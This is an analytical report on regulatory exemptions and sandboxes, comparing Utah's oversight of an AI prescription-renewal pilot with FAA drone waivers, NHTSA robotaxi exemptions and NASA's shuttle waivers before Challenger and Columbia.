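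It also agreed not to discipline doctors whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. In its FAQ, the office describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that clause. Patients can still sue, and privacy law still applies.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The AI checks the details against Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled, and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot change a dose or start a new drug. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew include common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances.

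The agreement set out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic must report monthly on how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The agreement lists the measures for judging each phase but gives no pass marks.

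### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published data from the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, 97% of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one doctor.

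At these rates, the AI recommended about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor approved about 655 of them and the second doctor another 43, leaving about 22 that neither approved. The AI declined to renew the other 280, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in about 87 of those.

The 97% figure favours Doctronic, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but apparently never the reverse. Doctronic would meet the 95% standard that Utah now sets for its newer pilots on this figure, but not on the first doctor's verdict alone. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the office has since started an independent review.

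An earlier update from the Utah Office of AI Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker might exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) supported a suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

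The state refused within a day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that writing the letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the state's open-meetings law. The safety argument was sound for the first phase, but it did not address the board's concern about later phases, in which the AI would act before any doctor reviewed the renewal.

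Two weeks later, the Utah Office of AI Policy gave a fuller answer in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics had pointed out that Doctronic's AI could see which drugs a patient had collected but not their full medical record, including test results and doctors' notes. Officials considered requiring access to that record or a free video appointment, but decided that Doctronic should only recommend these options and ask patients who declined for a reason. They argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

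The memo also supports this exception by citing laws in Utah and most other states that let pharmacists supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The office called such laws "a pre-existing precedent" for decisions based on limited information. It conceded that the comparison was incomplete, because pharmacists talk to patients face to face and because missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

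The office also argued, less convincingly, that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. But the memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, and proposes requiring laboratory results for several other listed drugs.

Even so, the office changed the agreement in response to the criticism. It removed the heart drug flecainide, which the memo had singled out, and the painkiller butalbital. Doctronic must now complete 250 supervised renewals in each group of medicines before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. The office also proposed deleting a clause in which Doctronic told users it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability. It could make these changes because it had kept the power to revise the terms. Critics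 could object to specific drugs and clauses because they could read the drug list and the company's terms of service.

### An extension and a draft law

Doctronic's first term ended in late October 2026. The state does not appear to have announced an extension, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot on 1 December as still running under an agreement. As of January 2025, the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* listed factors for extending an agreement, including whether the company's participation has benefited the programme and how much more the state could learn. Safety is not on the list, although officials may consider any other relevant factor. A pilot that has progressed slowly could have a good case for more time because most of the learning is still to come.

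In November the office published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. As Nonalgorithmic summarises it, an AI system would need a mitigation agreement to act before a clinician's review or without meaningful review. Checking only a sample of decisions, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Doctronic's second and third phases rely on these kinds of checks. The draft would also let patients sue whoever controls such a system, including its developer, for malpractice, and no agreement could waive that liability.

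The draft would make a waiver the only way to operate this kind of AI in Utah, rather than turning Doctronic's waiver into a general permission, as US regulators have done with some drone waivers. But waiver agreements can last three years at most, so a company with a successful product would have to stop offering it unless the legislature created a permanent route.

### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz's bill would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in charge of a federal sandbox. A company would identify the federal regulation hindering it, describe the benefits it expected, and explain how it would reduce risks to health, safety and consumers. The office would send the application to the agency responsible for the regulation, which would have 90 days to decide. If the agency did not answer in time, the office would assume the agency had no objection.

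| | Utah's programme | SANDBOX Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The AI office and the responsible agency, which must both sign | The responsible agency, with an appeal to the White House office |
| If the agency does not answer | There is no agreement | The waiver can go ahead |
| First term | Up to 12 months | Two years |
| Longest total | Three years | Ten years, through four renewals |
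| Reports to lawmakers | Every year, on agreements, findings and recommended laws | Every year, on the waivers and their results |
| Route to a permanent change | The legislature passes a law, or the agency changes its rule | The White House office recommends rules to amend or repeal, and Congress votes under an expedited procedure |

Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, describes the bill as part of a wider trend, as Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandboxes. The SANDBOX Act appears not to have become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it.

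The most important difference from Utah is that an agency's silence counts as approval. Suppose Benchmate's developer asked for a waiver from a federal laboratory-safety rule, and the agency had one chemist to assess forty such requests. In Utah the developer would have to wait for a signature. Under Cruz's bill it could get the waiver because the chemist was too busy to respond by the deadline, without anyone at the agency giving a reason. The deadline does stop an agency from blocking a harmless product indefinitely by ignoring the application. Congress could instead deal with that problem by requiring a written refusal, or by letting the company take a late agency to court.

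### Evidence for better rules, or deregulation by application

Supporters think that legislators write better rules after seeing a technology in use. Omaar argues in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* that avoiding AI does not make it safe and that sandboxes can give patients useful tools while limiting the risk. Keeping the old rule also has risks. The Utah office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and some of those patients may have had trouble getting a renewal.

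Critics see these waivers as a way to deregulate through individual applications. They argue that a company that could not persuade a legislature to repeal a rule can ask a sympathetic office to lift it for that company alone, and that each approval makes the next request look less unusual. They also object that the officials who approve a waiver later judge its results, even though their job includes encouraging innovation.

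Utah's record gives supporters some evidence. The pilot produced figures on how often doctors and the AI disagreed, which no legislator could have had in 2024, and the November draft deals with the kinds of review the pilot relies on. But the published data come from renewals that a doctor checked first, so they measure agreement with doctors and don't establish whether patients are safe without that check. Even data from unsupervised renewals could miss rare harms. If those renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such harm among 250 patients and a 29% chance among 1,250. The office also acknowledges that people who choose to use the system may differ from other patients in unknown ways, so it cannot simply compare the two groups.

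The evidence also only partly supports the critics. Utah doubled the number of extensions it could grant, and approved AI that diagnoses patients, apparently before it had published any results from renewals without a doctor's prior check. These decisions seem to reflect growing confidence more than evidence. But seven agreements in two years is far from wholesale deregulation, and the state tightened the terms of the most controversial one while it was running. A stronger test will come when a pilot produces poor results and the office has to decide whether to end it, which seems not to have happened yet.

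## Drones and driverless vehicles in US transport law

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has twice turned a series of individual drone exceptions into a general rule. Utah has not yet done this with its AI waivers. The FAA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars, both publish their exemptions with reasons, so readers can check whether one decision relied on another. The FAA cited its early drone exemptions when it granted thousands more. NHTSA has exempted very few driverless vehicles, and it is already rewriting the standards that make those exemptions necessary.

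### How the FAA treats precedent

The FAA may exempt someone from an aviation rule if the exemption is in the public interest. According to a court opinion on Justia, the petitioner must also explain either why the exemption would not reduce safety or how it would provide the same level of safety as the rule.

The FAA normally publishes a summary of each petition and usually gives the public 20 days to comment. It can skip this step for good cause. ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair firms, lists the four factors the FAA considers in deciding whether to do so: whether granting the petition would set a precedent, whether the FAA has already granted identical relief to others, whether delay would harm the petitioner, and whether the petitioner filed on time. A company that asks for a new kind of exemption is therefore more likely to face public comment than one that asks for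 an exemption a competitor already has.

This spares the FAA from hearing the same objections hundreds of times. But the public has its best chance to object when only one company wants the exemption, even though the danger may depend on how many companies eventually receive it. One drone over a closed film set hardly affects other aircraft, but thousands of drones across the country might.

### From six film companies to a general rule

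Many aviation rules assume that a pilot is on board. Astraeus Aerial, a company that wanted to film from drones, sought relief from about fifteen provisions listed in the FAA's decision, including one that requires an aircraft to carry its registration papers. In 2012, Congress allowed the government to let some drones fly without an airworthiness certificate before the FAA finished writing rules for them. The FAA used this power in September 2014 to exempt Astraeus and five other film and television companies (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions*, 2014).

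The FAA's web page *Section 333*, named after the section of the 2012 law, listed a "grant" for Astraeus and "summary grants" for the other five. The Astraeus decision seems to have served as a model from the start, and later decisions cited it. When another company asked to film on closed sets and collect aerial data, the FAA replied that it had already granted exemptions in circumstances "similar in all material respects", and cited Astraeus and several others by number.

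In spring 2015 the FAA used these precedents to set up a faster review process. Its early reviews had taken as long as 215 days, according to *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General. Under the new process, contractors checked each application against a template. If the applicant planned to fly much as earlier ones had, for example below 400 feet, by day, within sight and away from people and airports, the FAA issued a summary grant.

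The FAA granted 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May. It had approved more than 1,200 operators by that August, according to DOT Office of Inspector General's *Audit Initiated of FAA's Approval and Oversight Processes*. By July 2016, it had approved more than 5,500. The inspector general did not report how many applications the FAA refused.

When the FAA renewed an exemption, it did not always keep the original conditions. It kept them when it extended Astraeus's exemption to September 2017. In another amendment, it let Astraeus add new aircraft because the justification for the first decision "remains valid". But when a different operator renewed its exemption, the FAA replaced the old conditions with those it had since set for Aeryon Labs. Renewals could therefore bring old exemptions into line with newer ones.

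### What the audit found

The faster process was weak because the FAA compared applications with each other but did not verify, before or after approval, that operators understood the conditions or could meet them. One operator flew a mile from a major airport, although his exemption barred him from flying within five nautical miles of one without a formal agreement. He told the FAA that he had not read and understood his exemption. Officials advised a film company that its exemption did not allow a shoot, but the company went ahead with it.

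Exempt operators also had to report their flights every month. For four months, one operator's reports showed that it was flying at night, which its exemption prohibited. Nobody acted, because the office that received the reports did not routinely analyse them or share them with the office responsible for safety inspections. An inspector discovered the flights only after someone complained. In many cases the FAA did not know where an operator was based, because a lawyer had filed the application using the law firm's address.

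The number of drone sightings reported to the FAA, mostly by pilots, rose from 238 in 2014 to over 1,100 in 2015. These figures are poor evidence about the exemptions because the FAA had not verified the reports and many violations involved people who had no permission to fly. By April 2016 the agency had begun 30 enforcement actions, collected $22,805 in penalties, and sent at least 625 letters to educate operators about the rules.

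The FAA published Part 107, its general rule for small drones, in June 2016. The rule let companies fly drones weighing under 55 pounds by day and within sight without an exemption. Officials told the auditors that it was generally more permissive than the exemptions. For instance, it lets people qualify by passing a test of aeronautical knowledge instead of holding a pilot's licence, which exempt operators had needed. The auditors had found that the FAA never tested whether exempt operators knew the limits that applied to them, a problem the new test addressed.

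The FAA probably learned less from the exempt flights than one would expect given how many there were. It had proposed the rule in February 2015, before it began issuing summary grants quickly, and it was not routinely analysing the monthly reports. It also did not yet know what would happen if a small drone went into an aircraft engine. The exemptions showed that thousands of businesses wanted to fly drones in much the same way, which is a good reason to write a general rule, but they did not establish what the rule should require.

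### Waivers for flying at night

Part 107 still prohibited flying at night, over people or out of the operator's sight without a waiver. To get one, an operator had to show that the proposed flights would be as safe as flights under the rule. Within months the FAA had received more than 1,000 waiver applications and granted more than 300, according to TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process*.

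Vertical reported that an industry group counted 1,960 drone waivers in the first two years. Of these, 1,800 (92%) covered night flights, while only 23 covered flights beyond the operator's sight and 13 covered flights over people.

Although the number of exemptions grew, the FAA refused about 65% of the applications it decided for waivers to fly drones at night. By the end of 2017 it had received 4,837 of these applications and granted 1,233, or 25%, according to AINonline (2019). NCSL's *FAA Releases Draft Rule for Drone Flights Over People* (2019) reported that it had refused about 2,300. The remaining 1,300 or so were presumably still pending or had been withdrawn.

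A second audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), put the refusal rate for operational waivers at 73%. It attributed the refusals to the FAA's difficulties in getting enough information, handling the volume of requests and communicating with applicants. In particular, the FAA struggled to explain its refusals, which made it harder for applicants to submit better applications. The refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how many of the proposed flights were dangerous.

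The auditors warned that, as demand grew, slow or unresponsive reviews could lead more operators to fly without approval. Their motive would be much the same as that of an agency that reclassifies an AI system to avoid a rule, although the agency may be acting lawfully and the operators would not be.

In 2019 the FAA proposed to let drone pilots fly at night without a waiver. This time it cited experience under the waivers. NDTV quoted the agency as saying that it had granted 1,233 waivers through 2017 and had "not received any reports" of drone accidents. That is encouraging, but the auditors had found that few operators were inspected for compliance with their waivers. Nobody can calculate an accident rate without the number of flights, either. The FAA had also chosen these operators from a much larger group of applicants, so their good record might not hold for everyone the new rule would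 allow to fly.

The final version, the FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021), took effect that April. It kept the main precautions from the waivers but dropped the individual review. Pilots must fly with a light visible from three miles away and complete training or a test that covers night flying. According to the FAA's *Operations Over People General Overview*, typical flights would no longer need a waiver.

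The same rule allowed some routine flights over people, with which the FAA had far less experience. For these, the FAA relied instead on limits designed to keep a falling drone from seriously hurting anyone. In the version AINonline described, the limits included categories based on a drone's weight and how much energy it would transfer if it hit a person. A regulator can therefore write a general rule without a long record of waivers if it can measure the danger another way.

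### Exempting a vehicle from federal standards

US carmakers certify their own vehicles. No agency approves a new model before it goes on sale, but a company may not sell or deploy a vehicle that doesn't meet NHTSA's safety standards. Those standards assume a human driver and require, for example, a brake pedal. A company that wants to leave out such equipment can ask for a temporary exemption under regulations known as Part 555.

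NHTSA must find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of US vehicle safety law. The applicant must also qualify on one of four grounds, which OpenJurist's *49 USC 30113* and Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) set out between them:

- The company has tried in good faith to comply, and complying would cause it substantial economic hardship.
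- The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- It would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- Complying would prevent the company from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

The law limits exemptions on the last three grounds to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise this limit in steps to 100,000, but the Senate did not pass it. NHTSA must publish every application and let the public comment. Unlike the FAA, it must do this even when an application resembles an earlier one.

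| Applicant | Vehicle | Legal route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | A small, slow delivery vehicle with no room for people | Part 555, as a low-emission vehicle | NHTSA granted it in February 2020, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years |
| General Motors | A Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals | Part 555 | GM applied in 2018 and withdrew in 2020 |
| General Motors | The Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi | Part 555 | GM applied in 2022 and withdrew in 2024 |
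| Zoox | A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals | A separate exemption for demonstrations | NHTSA granted it in August 2025, without permission for paid rides |
| Zoox | The same robotaxi | Part 555, as equally safe overall | NHTSA granted it in July 2026, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years |

Nuro's exemption was the first for a vehicle designed to have no human driver, but it was a limited precedent for robotaxis because the vehicle carried only goods. NHTSA had to decide whether the vehicle could do without mirrors, a windscreen and one feature of its rear camera, but not how to protect passengers.

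GM withdrew both of its applications, so NHTSA never published a decision on them that Zoox or its critics could cite. GM dropped the Origin for business reasons after another of its driverless cars had seriously injured a pedestrian, so the withdrawals are weak evidence of whether NHTSA would have refused. NHTSA granted its first Part 555 exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls more than eight years after GM's first application.

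### Zoox's two exemptions

Zoox, which Amazon owns, at first certified that its robotaxi complied with the standards rather than asking for an exemption. NHTSA investigated, inspected two of the vehicles, and in December 2024 reported several apparent violations. After discussions with the agency, Zoox applied for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles. When NHTSA closed the investigation and granted the exemption on 4 August 2025, it required Zoox to cover or remove every statement that the vehicle met all the standards.

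This is a rare case in which a company stopped relying on its own reading of a rule and obtained an exemption with published terms. It did so because a regulator could examine the vehicle and disagree with that reading. OpenAI, Google and xAI faced no such inspection before they acted on disputed readings of their safety frameworks.

In April 2025, NHTSA opened the demonstration programme, which had covered only imported vehicles, to American ones. It announced Zoox's exemption as the first under the expanded programme. In its letter to the company, NHTSA relied on its earlier approach to imports to support the new exemption. The exemption covered only vehicles listed in an appendix, and Zoox could not charge for rides. The law does not require public comment on demonstration exemptions.

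Zoox applied under Part 555 later that month, asking for an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, windscreen wipers and crash protection. NHTSA asked it for more information and in March 2026 opened a 30-day comment period, which drew 120 comments. The public could read the application and the company's answers, though Zoox had asked NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential.

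NHTSA (2026) found that the standards would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Nuro had qualified on a different ground, so NHTSA could not repeat its earlier finding. The decision's abstract does not mention Nuro.

Zoox had to accept other conditions besides a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists the main ones. Trained staff must always be available to assist the vehicles remotely. The robotaxis may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Each month, Zoox must report events such as traffic citations and disengagements of the automated driving system. It must also be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. Carrier Management (2026) adds that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public and that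 its remote staff must work in the United States.

NHTSA kept the requirement, which it had also imposed on Nuro, to report on how the vehicle operates, but it has made the terms easier to change. It now sets many of them in an "operational authorization", which it can widen as the technology improves, or suspend or revoke. This lets NHTSA start cautiously and relax a restriction once Zoox has shown that it is unnecessary. It also means that the terms in force a year later may differ from those the public commented on. NHTSA said in its March notice that it would publish letters changing such terms, but it did not promise another comment period.

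### Safe brakes and an untested driver

NHTSA's finding that the robotaxi is equally safe does not cover how well it drives. The agency said it has no performance requirements for an automated system that replaces a human driver, and "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA can compare, for example, whether the robotaxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. The agency cannot refuse an exemption on the grounds that the software might fail to notice a cyclist.

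Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told an interviewer that Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driver would "operate appropriately". NHTSA therefore uses the exemption's conditions to monitor the automated driver's behaviour, which the legal test doesn't cover. Cathy Chase of the safety group Advocates for Highway Safety objects that there is "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe, and thinks the government is favouring mass deployment.

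Chase's objection applies equally to companies that need no exemption. Waymo's robotaxis still have steering wheels, so the company did not have to ask NHTSA for permission. A company that removes the wheel must report monthly and have a way to stop its fleet, even though the main risk comes from the software, which drives the same way with or without a wheel when nobody is in the driver's seat.

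### Removing the need for an exemption

NHTSA has also changed which vehicles can be exempted under Part 555. In a June 2025 letter to manufacturers, it said that the process, designed for conventional vehicles, was too slow for automated ones. In July 2026, alongside the Zoox decision, it issued an interim rule that lets it exempt vehicles built before the exemption takes effect. Zoox could then convert its demonstration fleet of 105 such vehicles to paid service.

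As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have decided an application from Robomart for another low-speed vehicle without a human driver on board. Robomart asked for an exemption from the same standard as Nuro did, so its case will be a better test than Zoox's of whether NHTSA treats Nuro's exemption as a precedent.

NHTSA is also amending the standards themselves. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists the other changes. NHTSA has proposed updates to three of the eight standards from which Zoox has an exemption and announced plans to update four more. The eighth, for window glass, is not on the list. The agency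 says exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary" once the changes are complete.

There is a good case for changing the brake rule. A brake pedal protects nobody in a car that no human can drive, and if every robotaxi maker needs the same exemption, the problem is probably the rule. But NHTSA proposed the change a month before it granted Zoox's commercial exemption, so data from Zoox's paid service cannot have informed the proposal. NHTSA instead intends to use those data to help develop a national standard for automated driving, and it is funding a group of experts to speed up that work over three years.

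If NHTSA removes the old equipment requirements before it writes the new driving standard, a company could launch a robotaxi without pedals and avoid the conditions attached to Zoox's exemption. The company would still have to report certain crashes under an existing NHTSA order, but no exemption would require it to report monthly on its software or keep trained staff ready to help. When the FAA ended most waivers for night drone flights, it kept the requirements for lights and training. NHTSA has not yet said which of Zoox's conditions, if any, it would apply to all companies.

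Tesla may not need an exemption either. As of August 2026 it had not requested one for its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, because it expected the government to remove the standards that would have required one. Rob Grant, a former executive at several driverless-car companies, told Axios that NHTSA's decision to exempt Zoox would help Tesla certify its own vehicle, because the agency had now put on record that the driving system's performance is not central to meeting the standards.

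## NASA's waivers before the losses of Challenger and Columbia

NASA, the US space agency, required written reasons before it flew a space shuttle with parts that broke its own safety rules. Engineers and managers wrote these reasons for each other, and NASA, unlike the transport regulators, did not publish them. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986 and Columbia on its return to Earth in February 2003, each with seven people on board. NASA had known of the fault in each case for years and had repeatedly judged the shuttle safe to fly with it. Internal justification alone therefore failed to prevent either accident, but the accidents cannot show whether publication would have helped.

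### Permission to fly with a known weakness

NASA's 1977 shuttle rules required most systems to be "fail-safe", meaning the crew could still end a mission safely after one failure. This requirement left out the main structure, the pressure vessels and the heat shield, which failed on Columbia.

According to the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, engineers rated each part by what would happen if it failed. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill someone, and Criticality 1R, for "redundant", if that could happen only when both the part and its backup failed. Any part that was not fail-safe counted as Criticality 1 and needed a waiver. NASA kept a list of these parts, with a "rationale for retention" that explained the case for flying with each one.

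A launch constraint, by contrast, arose from a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching, according to the Rogers Commission. It was supposed to remain until engineers had fixed the cause or had good reason to think the problem would not occur on the next flight. In practice, a manager could waive the constraint for one flight at a time without removing it. The manager was meant to explain each waiver at the flight readiness review, a series of meetings in which contractors reported to project managers, who then reported to the shuttle programme office in Houston and to headquarters.

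### The 1983 waiver for the booster seals

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was built from a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping, the second as a backup to the first. The boosters' maker, Morton Thiokol, had predicted that the joint would close under pressure. In a 1977 test it opened instead, which meant the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".

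NASA nevertheless rated the joint 1R in 1980, noting that nobody knew whether the backup would seal above about 40% of the expected maximum pressure. After more tests, Marshall's managers accepted Ray's conclusion and moved the joint to Criticality 1 on 17 December 1982, which meant it needed a waiver. Unlike most of the reclassifications in US agencies' AI inventories, this one put the item in a stricter class.

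Headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle officials told the Commission that NASA had approved it so that the flight could go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection.

The written case relied partly on the precedent of the Titan rocket, which had flown successfully with similar joints. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the hot gas away from its O-ring, while Thiokol's rings had only putty in front of them. The case also cited test results suggesting that the backup ring would stay in place, although NASA had just reclassified the joint because that ring might not.

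Glynn Lunney, who then ran the shuttle programme, said he had approved the waiver assuming that the backup would work unless the parts fitted together unusually badly. Neither the list nor the waiver mentioned this assumption, so a reviewer who checked the written reasons would have missed one that mattered to Lunney. Most problem reports also continued to list the joint as 1R, and one tracking system still did five weeks after the accident.

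### Six waivers of one constraint

In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the primary O-ring in the nozzle joint had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches of material, though the predicted maximum was 0.070. The backup ring had held, but it was damaged too. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a launch constraint on all later flights. He waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

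Mulloy's technical reason was that engineers believed putty had hidden the faulty ring during a leak test, so they raised the test pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch to blow through the putty. But the higher pressure also left holes in the putty that directed hot gas onto the rings. Nozzle-seal problems had risen from 12% of flights to 56% after an earlier pressure increase, and they rose to 88% at 200 pounds.

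NASA placed the constraint on the nozzle joint but not on the field joints between the main booster sections, although it had formally decided that the field joints' backup seal was unreliable. A field joint later failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had been wrong for one joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other. He replied that the weaker leak test explained the nozzle failure, and that the field joints were already getting the 200-pound test.

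Marshall did not tell the programme office about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any briefing document for a readiness review. The 1983 waiver had a written case and signatures from two levels of management above Marshall, but in 1985 the same manager imposed the constraint and lifted it each time.

In December, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in the tracking system, which would have ended the need for a waiver before each flight. Thiokol engineer Brian Russell gave 17 reasons for closing it, although his colleagues were still looking for a fix. He told the Commission that he had done so because Marshall had asked him to. One commissioner concluded that somebody didn't want "to be bothered with flight-by-flight reviews". Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but staff recorded the problem as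 closed on 23 January 1986. Challenger took off five days later with no recorded constraint or waiver.

### Who could read the reasons

Many people with a strong interest in the seals did not know about the problem. John Young, the chief astronaut, later called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no dependable backup. There is no sign that the outside safety panel that advised NASA ever examined the joint.

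If NASA had published the 1982 rationale, engineers outside Marshall and Thiokol could have read it, and one of them might have noticed that it contradicted the joint's new rating. NASA might still not have listened, since it had not acted on Ray's warnings for five years. Because of the secrecy, much of the information never reached the senior reviewers, so the case is also a poor test of how well internal review can work.

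### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and called the pattern behind it the "normalization of deviance". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) applies the idea to both accidents. In Columbia's case, the fault was insulating foam that kept breaking off the fuel tank during launch.

| Step | Booster seals | Foam |
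|---|---|---|
| An anomaly: something happens that the design does not allow | Hot gas erodes an O-ring on the second flight, in 1981 | Foam hits the shuttle and damages its heat-resistant tiles |
| A technical justification | After more erosion in 1984, engineers calculate that it cannot exceed 0.090 inches and show that a ring missing 0.095 inches still seals | NASA already expects to replace tiles after flights, so it treats the damage as maintenance |
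| An uneventful flight | The next shuttle returns safely with more heat damage to its seals | A shuttle returns safely in October 2002 after a large piece of foam hits one of its boosters |
| A wider definition of acceptable risk | In 1985, managers accept hot gas getting past the first ring | NASA gives the October strike a lower rating than earlier losses of foam from the same place, and keeps flying |

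The steps then repeat from the new, wider limit. The Board says the first decision to accept the damage "established a precedent". After that, engineers took new damage as evidence that the part was behaving as they had predicted.

For the seals, managers cited the precedent in writing. After hot gas passed the first ring in two field joints in January 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that named cold weather as a factor. The analysis reached headquarters as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The chart referred to the review of a 1984 flight and called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy," although NASA had formally decided two years earlier that the joint was not redundant.

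A safe return is weak evidence that a fault is harmless. Even if the seals had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle on each launch, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number completed before Challenger was lost. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. The Board thought this comparison was possible only in hindsight, because people playing Russian roulette know they might die, whereas NASA's staff judged one launch at a time and believed each was safe.

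The Board overstates one parallel between the accidents. It says that NASA downgraded the booster's field joint from Criticality 1 to 1R before Challenger, much as it later downgraded the foam. According to the Rogers Commission, the joint stayed in Criticality 1, and the paperwork listing it as 1R was wrong.

### Engineers who saw the danger

Some engineers never came to regard the damage as normal, which is a problem for Vaughan's account. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers that a failed field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals, though he admitted he had not told "the right people".

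On the evening before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C). According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's staff then conferred in private, and a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund dropped his objection, and Thiokol recommended launching. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overridden their engineers "to accommodate a major customer".

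This looks more like commercial pressure than a shared change in what people saw as normal. But the engineers' reasoning also shows some normalization. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under conditions that earlier flights had covered. The 53°F limit was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, on which hot gas had passed two field-joint seals, and nobody had shown that temperature to be safe.

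The earlier acceptances also changed what the engineers had to prove. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that evening it felt it had to prove the motor would fail. The data it presented could not prove this. That night's temperature comparison covered only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

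Normalization therefore explains fairly well why NASA kept flying until 1985, and why the objectors then faced such a high burden of proof. It does not explain why Thiokol's managers reversed a recommendation their engineers still supported. Normalization fits the years before Columbia's last flight better, because the Board found no record of growing alarm about foam comparable to the one the booster engineers left. Once Columbia was in orbit, however, managers refused engineers' request for pictures of the damage.

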